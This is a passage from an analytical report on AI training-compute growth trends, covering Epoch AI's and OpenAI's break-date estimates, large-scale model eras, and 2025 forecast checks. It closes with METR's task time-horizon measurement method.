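Even with a developer's full records, analysts would have to decide what to count as training compute. Most of a language model's training compute used to go into pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Later stages, called post-training, include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Epoch AI's definition of training compute includes both pretraining and post-training, though its estimation guide also has a separate column for fine-tuning,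 which is further training of an existing model.

Until recently, it hardly mattered whether an estimate of training compute included post-training. Epoch AI says that developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024. It also cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect growth that fast to continue for much more than a year, but even a short burst could separate estimates that include post-training from those that don't.

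Grok 4 may be an example. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If this accounts for the whole difference between 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4, reinforcement learning would have grown from about 5% of the total to a third. A series that included reinforcement learning would show 43% growth between the two models, while a series limited to pretraining would show none.

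Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate from chip time than pretraining compute, because the model spends much of that time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in its main text, but its appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. Applying a pretraining rate to all the chip time could therefore overstate total compute considerably.

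A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate training data. Epoch AI says that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating the games it learned from. OpenAI's comparison with AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero used more than 200 times as much compute as Epoch AI now lists. If Epoch AI's figure leaves out the simulated games, that choice changes the estimate far more than any plausible arithmetic error would.

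Developers of language models now use larger models to write training data for smaller ones. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it could count the same training run toward many different models, but without it the total is lower than the compute needed to build the smaller model from scratch.

Experiments are a much larger omission. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending paid for trial runs, data generation, unreleased models and other research.

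Excluding this work doesn't distort growth rates as long as its share of compute stays constant, but that share can change. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

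## Dating the start of fast compute growth

Every system on OpenAI's 2018 chart dated from 2012 or later, so the chart alone couldn't show that growth had sped up. In a November 2019 addendum, OpenAI provided that evidence by adding results from 1959 to 2012, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Training compute for the older systems had doubled about every two years, which is close to the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law. OpenAI saw two distinct eras in the combined data, with training compute doubling every 3.4 months from about 2012.

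OpenAI read the 2012 date off the chart and gave no statistical test for it. The older batch of data also ends in 2012, and a newer, denser one begins. Epoch AI counts ten papers in the older batch, or about one every five years. If growth had sped up in 2009, data this sparse could easily have failed to show it, and the change would have seemed to happen in 2012.

OpenAI also observed that AI's booms and busts had little visible effect on the compute trend before 2012. But a boom lasting a few years would have been very hard to detect with so few data points, each accurate only to about a factor of ten.

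### Splitting the data at 2010 or 2012

For its 2022 paper, Epoch AI collected more of the older systems and fitted separate straight lines to log compute before and after an assumed break date. To get intervals, it redrew the sample at random 1,000 times, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, and refitted the lines each time. The table compares two possible dates, with 95% intervals in brackets. R² is the share of the variation in log compute that a line accounts for.

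| | Split at the start of 2010 | Split at the start of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems before | 19 | 26 |
| Doubling time before | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) |
| R² before | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Earlier line ends at | 2 × 10^14 FLOP | 3 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Later line starts at | 1 × 10^15 FLOP | 1 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Systems after | 98 | 91 |
| Doubling time after | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |
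| R² after | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract rounds these results to 20 months before the break and 6 after. The conclusion gives 18 months for the earlier period, which falls within both intervals but matches neither line.

Because the doubling times barely changed, Epoch AI left the start of fast growth somewhere between 2010 and 2012. It made 2010 the default on historical grounds. Many people date the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, from AlexNet's competition win in September 2012. An appendix to the paper argues that earlier systems already had AlexNet's main features:

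- Researchers were training image-recognition networks on graphics cards by 2006, and one group had explained the benefits in 2005.
- Some networks from 2010 had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
- Neural networks had already set records at reading handwritten digits and at a language task by 2010.
- Speech researchers came to expect major advances from deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

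Epoch AI used the history of deep learning to choose 2010 as the start. That history is reasonable evidence of when researchers took up deep learning, but it doesn't show when compute growth changed. The use of graphics cards alone would support 2005 or 2006 equally well. And because Epoch AI chose the date this way, its match with the rise of deep learning isn't evidence that deep learning caused the speed-up.

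### What the two fits imply about the date

The later line's higher R² with the 2010 split, 0.70 instead of 0.58, is not a good reason to prefer that date. R² tends to rise when a sample covers a longer period, and the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 raise it for whichever line includes them. Adding them to the earlier line raises its R² from 0.77 to 0.83. A fair comparison would, for each candidate date, add up the squared errors of both lines over all the systems.

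The levels of the lines are more informative. With the 2010 split, the later line starts at about five times the level where the earlier one ends. With the 2012 split, the jump is about thirtyfold, which would have taken roughly eight years at the old growth rate. Epoch AI saw no noticeable discontinuity in the transition, so a thirtyfold jump at the start of 2012 is hard to believe. If the later line is extended backwards, it crosses the earlier one in roughly 2008 or 2009 with either split. These dates are rough because they come from rounded figures, and a fit that forced the lines to meet would also change their slopes.

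The systems from 2010 and 2011 also suggest that compute had risen above the old trend before AlexNet. The pre-2010 trend line reaches only about 4 × 10^14 FLOP when extended to the end of 2011. All ten systems from those two years in Epoch AI's current list of notable models are above the line. On average, they used about 20 times as much compute as the line predicts.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the older systems were very scattered. An R² of 0.77 on a line that rises by ten orders of magnitude implies that a typical system was off the line by a factor of perhaps 20 to 40. It would still be surprising for a group of ten independent systems to lie 20 times above the line, but several of these came from the same laboratory. The data therefore lean towards a break before 2012 but don't rule out 2012.

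### Why the date and the growth rate depend on each other

If the two trend lines must meet, the choice of break date affects the growth rate after the break. A later break extends the slow trend, so compute must then grow faster to reach the same endpoint. The table below extends the earlier line from the 2012 split to each break date and shows the growth rate needed from there to reach 6 × 10^22 FLOP in February 2022, where the later line ends.

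| Break at the start of | Level at the break | Doubling time needed | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP | 6.3 months | 3.7x |
| 2010 | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| 2012 | 3.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 5.0 months | 5.3x |
| 2014 | 7.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 4.2 months | 7.2x |

Moving the break by six years almost doubles the yearly growth factor, even though the data at the end stay the same. Epoch AI avoids this by fitting separate lines that don't have to meet at the break. The 2012 split gives a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 5.0 because the thirtyfold jump between the lines accounts for part of the rise. So the finding that the break date hardly affects the growth rate depends on allowing that jump.

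Starting later can also steepen the trend if growth sped up gradually, since a later start drops the slower years.

An unusually small early system steepens the trend more when there are fewer other systems. If 15 systems were spread evenly over the five years of OpenAI's data, making the earliest one ten times smaller would shorten a 3.4-month doubling time to about 3.2 months. With 98 systems spread over 12 years, the same change would shorten a 5.6-month doubling time by about a day.

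Comparing only two systems makes the problem much worse. In its summary of the 2022 paper, Epoch AI wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. The paper's fitted line rises by a factor of only about 60 million over the same period. The larger figure probably compares a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021 or 2022. If it were treated as a trend, it would mean that compute doubled every 4.4 months.

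### Few systems around the break

Epoch AI's list shows these years in more detail. The averages below are geometric means, which suit data that vary by factors of ten or more.

| Year | Systems | Smallest (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Average (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 2011 | 5 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | 8 | 4.3 × 10^15 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^16 |
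| 2013 | 10 | 4.8 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 2014 | 14 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^17 |

Average compute rose about 45-fold between 2010 and 2012, then fell in 2013. The largest system of 2011 used no more compute than the largest of 2010, but the maximum then rose elevenfold in 2012. An analyst using the average would date fast growth from 2010, while one using the largest systems might date it from 2012. AlexNet doesn't stand out on either measure, since an image system published two months earlier used slightly more compute.

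The table also contains fewer independent observations than systems. IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, built four of the five systems from 2011. Three of the eight from 2012 are versions of one University of Toronto project, and the largest of these used 63 times as much compute as the smallest. Including a different version of that project could move the 2012 average noticeably.

Epoch AI's larger database has hardly helped to date the start of fast growth. Its trend since 2010 now covers more than four times as many systems as in 2022, but the number from 2010 and 2011 rose only from seven to ten.

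The 2022 paper had 19 systems from the 58 years before 2010. Heim's dataset had even fewer older systems. According to *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, 45 of the dataset's 57 systems date from 2012 or later, which leaves 12 from the previous 55 years.

Many of the estimates also rest on guesses. When a paper didn't say which graphics card its developers had used, Epoch AI often guessed from the year of publication. This is sensible for a single system, but it builds the improvement of graphics cards into the trend. Epoch AI also often assumed 10% utilization, whereas OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics cards and 17% for ordinary processors. If researchers moved from processors to graphics cards around 2010, a wrong utilization assumption for either could create a small jump at about the time of the claimed break, but a twofold or threefold error wouldn't explain a thirtyfold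 gap.

### How 2010 became the usual starting point

Later analyses have mostly taken the 2010 date as given. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports compute growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, based on a regression that leaves out older models to focus on recent trends. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses Epoch AI's larger database and includes the older period. It reports that compute doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. That supports the earlier finding of slow growth before the break, but the article starts its modern trend line at 2010 without testing other dates.

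*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) refers to growth of 4 to 5x a year "since the beginning of the deep learning era in 2010". It cites Epoch AI's 2024 analysis for this, but that analysis couldn't have established the date. Epoch AI searched for breaks only in data from 2010 onwards and excluded any date with fewer than ten models on either side, so it could not have found a break in 2010. Even in the current list, the tenth model dates from October 2011, so a break at the start of 2012 would barely qualify.

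A proper test would need models from both sides and would try many dates. *TasteVal* (2026) does this for a different series, a measure of AI systems' judgement about research experiments. At every release date with at least three models on each side, it fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It then calculates the Chow statistic, which measures how much the two lines improve on a single line:

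F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

Here S is the squared error of the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the squared errors of the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The estimated break is the date with the largest F. As with Christiano's test, the threshold for significance has to allow for the search over possible break dates.

Uncertainty about when fast growth began also makes the growth rate less certain. *TasteVal* re-estimates the start date in each random resample of its data, and its interval for the doubling time after that date is narrower when the date is held fixed. Epoch AI's intervals of 5.0 to 6.2 months and 4.9 to 6.7 months each assume a fixed date, so they leave out this uncertainty.

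None of these later analyses has run such a test on the 2010 or 2012 break, though better data may now exist. Epoch AI's database includes 215 models from before 2010. If the same share of them have compute estimates as in the database overall, a test could use about 80, roughly four times as many as in 2022. The additional models would help estimate the slow trend more precisely, but they wouldn't fill the gap around 2010.

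Fast compute growth may not have an exact start date. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that the difference between growth before and after 2010 could reflect a smooth acceleration, and left the question for later work. A smooth acceleration would fit the lack of a visible jump, and choosing between 2010 and 2012 would then mostly mean choosing where to divide a continuous curve.

By November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard had stopped using 2010 as the starting point for its headline compute trend. The trend now covers frontier language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown 5x a year, doubling every 5.2 months. That is close to the growth rates Epoch AI finds for notable models since 2010, but it comes from a different group of models and can't be used to date the start of fast growth.

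### How much faster growth became

The speed-up is far more certain than its date. In the 2022 paper, compute doubled 3.8 times as often after the break as before it if the break is placed in 2010, and 3.4 times as often if it is placed in 2012. These ratios are still 2.6 and 2.3 when calculated from the slowest growth in the estimated range for the later period and the fastest in the range for the earlier one.

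If the pre-2010 trend had continued, training compute would have reached about 2 × 10^16 FLOP by February 2022. Epoch AI's trend line for the later period reaches 6 × 10^22 FLOP by then, almost three million times higher. Even the smallest notable model that Epoch AI now lists from 2019 to 2021 used more training compute than the old trend predicts for 2022.

The speed-up also appears among record-setting systems. In the 2022 paper, the doubling time of their training compute fell from 19.9 months before 2010 (95% interval 14.4 to 30.4) to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016 (3.1 to 11.9). These estimates use only ten and seven systems, respectively, so they add modest support.

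Missing older papers are unlikely to have created the contrast in growth rates. Epoch AI expected that a larger sample would mainly add low-compute, little-cited systems from the later part of the pre-2010 period, because papers from earlier decades are harder to find. Those additions would flatten the pre-2010 trend and make the later speed-up look slightly larger.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is much less reliable as a description of growth since the break. It implies that compute doubled about seven times as often as before 2012, roughly twice the speedup Epoch AI found. The estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's data don't cover the years after 2017, not because of the choice of start date.

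## Deciding whether compute growth changed again after 2015

The third era in Epoch AI's 2022 paper begins with AlphaGo, the Go-playing system DeepMind built in late 2015. Epoch AI argued that large companies then began training a separate group of models with far more compute than other models of the time. Compute for these large-scale models doubled only about every 10 months, while compute for the rest, which Epoch AI calls regular-scale models, kept doubling every 5 to 6 months.

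The paper's abstract says large-scale models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as regular-scale ones, while its conclusion says 100 to 1,000 times. Both ranges appear because the gap between the fitted lines shrinks, from about 1,300 times in 2016 to about 30 times by February 2022.

### How models entered the large-scale group

Epoch AI chose the large-scale models the same way as the low-compute systems it dropped, by eye first and then with a statistical rule to match. The rule compares each model with others published within two years of it:

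Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log C among its neighbours. A model counted as large-scale if its Z was at least 0.76, which, given how scattered the data are, means roughly ten times the typical compute of the time.

Epoch AI named 13 models that could reasonably go on either side of the threshold, including OpenAI's game-playing system OpenAI Five and its image generator DALL-E. The whole group has only 16 to 20 members, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. To see how much these close calls mattered, Epoch AI refitted the trends for 2016 to 2022 with lower thresholds (95% intervals in brackets).

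| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 months |

The slower growth at the top doesn't depend on the exact threshold. But this check can't show that there really are two groups, because using any threshold assumes there are.

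### Two groups or one scattered trend

To find a trend break, an analyst compares growth before and after a date. Epoch AI instead sorted models by their compute, the same quantity whose trend it was measuring. The models with the most compute would therefore lie above the rest whether or not the trend had changed.

A single trend with a lot of scatter could produce much of what Epoch AI found. If log compute followed a bell curve around one trend, about 22% of models would exceed the 0.76 threshold, or 19 of the 83 models in the table above, and 20 actually did. The paper's fit also implies that models since 2016 were typically above or below their common trend line by a factor of about 20. Splitting a bell curve that wide at 0.76 would leave the upper group with roughly 200 times the average compute of the rest, so a gap of two orders of magnitude isn't evidence of a second group either.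 The lowest threshold gives Epoch AI's reading more support, since 32 models exceeded it and a bell curve would give about 24. That excess could reflect a real cluster of very large models or skewed scatter around a single trend.

Training compute for large-scale models also can't grow more slowly than the average forever, because the group consists of models far above the average. If both of Epoch AI's trend lines continued, they would meet in about 2027, and the large-scale models would be of ordinary size.

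Keeping all the models in one series gives a more direct test of a break. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 5.3 months up to 2016 (3.9 to 8.5) and 6.7 months afterwards (4.9 to 10.0). The trend line for the later period starts about three times higher than the earlier one ends, a small step for data that scatter by a factor of 20. So the full series has no clear break around 2015.

### The two largest AlphaGo systems

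Epoch AI's main fits include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, which raise the early end of the large-scale trend line and make it much flatter. Within the large-scale group, compute doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months after that, and the later line starts at about 1/30 of the compute level where the earlier one ends. The 10-month doubling time therefore averages over a period of fast growth, a drop and a period of slower growth.

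Epoch AI also refitted the trend in record-setting models without the two systems. Excluding them shortened the doubling time for record training compute since 2016 from 8.5 to 7.5 months, and the line fitted much better, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.93. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 7.2 months for records before 2016, so most of the slowdown among records came from these two systems, both built by one developer.

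A jump in level remains. The line for earlier records ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next one starts at 1 × 10^21 even without the two AlphaGo systems. Newer data fill in most of this gap. Epoch AI's current list includes a language model from September 2014 at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP and another from December 2014 at 3.0 × 10^20. The second is close to the first AlphaGo, which came ten months later at 3.8 × 10^20. So the jump in compute for the largest training runs began before AlphaGo and happened in more than one step.

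The same list gives AlphaGo Master only 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. With that figure and the lower one for AlphaGo Zero, neither system is an outlier, so a new fit that included them should look much like the old fits that excluded them.

### Epoch AI's other explanations

Epoch AI acknowledged that it wasn't confident in the distinction between the two groups, and that the slower growth at the top might be noise. It still preferred two trends to a single one that slowed after 2017, partly because a single fast trend had failed to predict what came next and because it thought companies had sharply increased spending on a few flagship projects.

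The cost estimates in the paper give the spending argument only limited support. They are $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft player) in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These rough figures suggest an exceptional effort at DeepMind more than a lasting rise in budgets across the industry.

Epoch AI thought the slowdown, if real, might have come from the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large training clusters, or budget limits. It also suggested that companies might have trained larger models without publishing them, in which case the slowdown would exist only in the data.

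### Which part of the record slowed

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It replaced the large-scale group with the ten largest models at any given time and recommended a single figure for recent growth, 4 to 5x a year. Most of its series grew at close to that rate.

| Series | Period up to May 2024 | Growth a year |
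|---|---|---|
| All notable models | since 2010 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Ten largest models | since about 2018 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1 to 7.3) |
| OpenAI's top models | since 2017 | 5.3x (2.5 to 10.2) |
| Google DeepMind's top models | since 2012 | 4.9x (3.8 to 6.1) |
| Meta's top models | since 2015 | 7.1x (4.8 to 10.1) |

These series share many of the same models, so their agreement is less impressive than six separate results would be.

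Epoch AI then compared a steady exponential with three alternatives: a change of slope, a change of slope with a jump, and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. It scored them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Across all notable models, steady growth scored best, but not by much. When Epoch AI redrew the sample at random, a change of slope beat steady growth 42% of the time.

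That is why Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. The best fit with a change of slope has growth of 5.6x a year since December 2018, but the interval for that rate runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. Some of the resampled fits evidently placed the break so late that almost any slope would fit the few models after it. Two years of new data didn't settle much either, since growth after February 2022 was an estimated 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

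The ten largest models gave a much clearer result. Every version of the fit preferred a slowdown to steady growth of 5.3x a year.

| Fit to the ten largest models | Best break date | Growth after the break | BIC improvement over one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of slope, all models | January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) | 38 |
| Change of slope and a jump, all models | June 2018 | 4.4x (3.7 to 5.3) | 44 |
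| Change of slope, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | January 2018 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 21 |
| Change of slope and a jump, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | August 2018 | 4.8x (3.8 to 6.0) | 19 |

Adding a break improves BIC by about 20 to 40, and a difference above 10 is conventionally considered very strong evidence. Searching for the best break date inflates these improvements, but probably not enough to erase them. The size of the slowdown is much less certain, because growth after the break could be anywhere from 3.3x to 4.8x depending on the fit. All four best dates fall in 2018, more than two years after the third era supposedly began, and only one of the four date intervals reaches back to 2015.

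Epoch AI suggested that early deep learning experiments had used little of the available compute, which let developers scale up quickly on small clusters. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation.

Compute growth for the ten largest language models slowed later, in about mid-2020, once they had caught up with the overall frontier. Growth for Google DeepMind's top models also seemed to slow in 2018 according to the BIC, but the more complicated fits were no better at predicting held-out models, so Epoch AI kept a single line. The evidence for slower growth therefore comes only from the models trained with the most compute.

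### Testing the old trends on the models of 2025

Checking these trends against later models tests them better than fitting the same data again. The table below extends four published trends to 2025 and compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for that year.

| Trend | Starting point | Forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, October 2017 | 7 × 10^31 by the end of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, the largest known run) |
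| Epoch AI, 2022, large-scale: every 10.7 months | 6 × 10^23, February 2022 | 7 × 10^24 in spring 2025 | 1.4 × 10^26 (average of the five largest) |
| Epoch AI, 2022, regular-scale: every 5.9 months | 2 × 10^22, February 2022 | 2 × 10^24 in spring 2025 | 1.7 × 10^24 (average of the other 17) |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 4 to 5x a year | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25, December 2023 | 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 in July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

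OpenAI's trend was too high by a factor of about 140,000. On that trend, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have happened in early 2021, more than four years before it did. The largest known data centre in November 2026 would need almost 4,000 years to perform the projected 7 × 10^31 operations at 40% utilization.

Part of the error comes from the starting point. Using the revised figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, lowers the forecast to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still 600 times too high. Growth also did not continue at the pace the forecast assumed. As Epoch AI's paper notes, Lohn and Musser concluded in 2022 that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties made that pace unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

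The large-scale trend missed in the other direction. The five largest of the 22 models listed for 2025, about the share that the 0.76 threshold would select, used on average 20 times as much compute as the trend predicts. Most of them are closed models whose compute estimates are uncertain, but the errors would all have to be large and in the same direction to explain such a miss. The regular-scale trend was almost exactly right. Together, the two trends predicted that large-scale models would use about 4 times as much compute as regular-scale models by 2025, but they used about 80 times as much.

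So the evidence doesn't support treating the third era as a separate, slower trend. The largest models still use far more compute than typical ones, as the paper proposing that era observed, but compute for both has grown at similar rates over the longer run. There is better evidence for a slowdown among the ten largest models around 2018, and the 4 to 5x annual growth that Epoch AI later recommended assuming predicted Grok 4's training compute well. However, that test covers only 19 months, which is too short to distinguish 4x from 5x.

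### The growth rate in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, although its chart uses Epoch AI's data. If that pace held until 2030, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025.

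A change in the past year would barely affect a growth rate measured since 2020, especially when the largest known run dates from July 2025. Looking at single years doesn't solve the problem, as the largest model from each year in Epoch AI's list shows.

| Year | Largest model | Training compute (FLOP) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 8.7 × 10^21 | |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10^23 | 13x |
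| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8x |
| 2021 | FLAN | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6.5x |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.4x |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 19x |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.8x |
| 2025, to September | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 13x |

Growth averaged 4.8x a year over the whole period, but only one of the seven yearly changes was close to that. By September 2026, Grok 4 had held the record for 14 months, about as long as GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra had each held it before a larger model appeared.

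Yearly medians are no steadier. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that median training compute for notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025, and uses the second figure as its growth rate. Neither figure is a good guide to the underlying trend. Much of the 48-fold rise probably comes from a change in which models people listed. More than a third of the 2023 models on Epoch AI's list used less than 10^22 FLOP, compared with fewer than a tenth of the 2024 models.

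The most interesting hint of a new slowdown is a disclosure by Anthropic, reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. A reply to that post specifies that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more. If the limit applied to those as well, Anthropic's training compute would have grown by at most about 2.3x a year since Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, for which Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The disclosure does not establish that, because it covers only most of the models, but it shows that a model can be near the frontier in 2026 with at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

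OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which could also look like the start of a slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the choice to a shortage of computing power that kept companies from scaling up pretraining while also serving users and running experiments. It describes the shortage as easing. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

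Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed more clearly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 but has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply while the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that their share could keep rising for a few more years, after which their compute growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

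Developers have also been training their models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to these longer training runs, and expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 2.9x, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips.

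## How task horizons are measured and where the 2024 claim began

Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon series in a 2025 paper. They fitted the main trend to 12 models released over six years, far fewer than the 428 in Epoch AI's latest compute trend. The paper also raised the possibility that growth sped up in 2024, based on only the last seven of the 12 models.

### Timing people on the tasks

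The measurement starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score automatically. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them:

- 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote for the paper and calls software atomic actions (SWAA)
- 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from 1 minute to 30 hours
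- 7 machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench, another METR collection, each rated at eight hours

Some examples give a sense of the range.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
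| 8 hours | make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR then timed skilled people on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

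Ignoring failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed at them in more than half of their attempts. Kwa and colleagues think this could lead them to underestimate how fast AI is improving. But many failures had little to do with difficulty. The pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task, and some people lacked experience with a particular tool.

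Task lengths also depend on who does the work. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon therefore means roughly an hour's work for a capable newcomer. If the ratio between the two groups' times is about the same for all tasks, the choice of group changes every horizon by the same factor and does not affect the growth rate.

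### From success rates to a horizon

Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, though METR now uses six runs. Every run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The paper's equation for the same curve is p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

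Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. The curve through those two results has β = 1 and crosses 50% at one hour, which is midway between 15 minutes and four hours on a logarithmic scale. It predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
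| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the real data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both grew at almost the same rate, so using 50% rather than 80% makes little difference to the trend.

The curve averages over tasks that vary a lot in difficulty for AI. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of tasks could therefore have given GPT-5 a noticeably different horizon. But a harder selection would lower all models' horizons together, which is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

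### The seven-month trend

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 / b. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the groups of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the runs 10,000 times. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon.

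The table gives the horizons of nine models that set records. The first three figures come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, and the rest come from the paper.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4, updated version | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
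| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |

A line fitted to just these nine also gives a doubling time of 207 days, so they represent the full series well.

### How the 2024 claim arose

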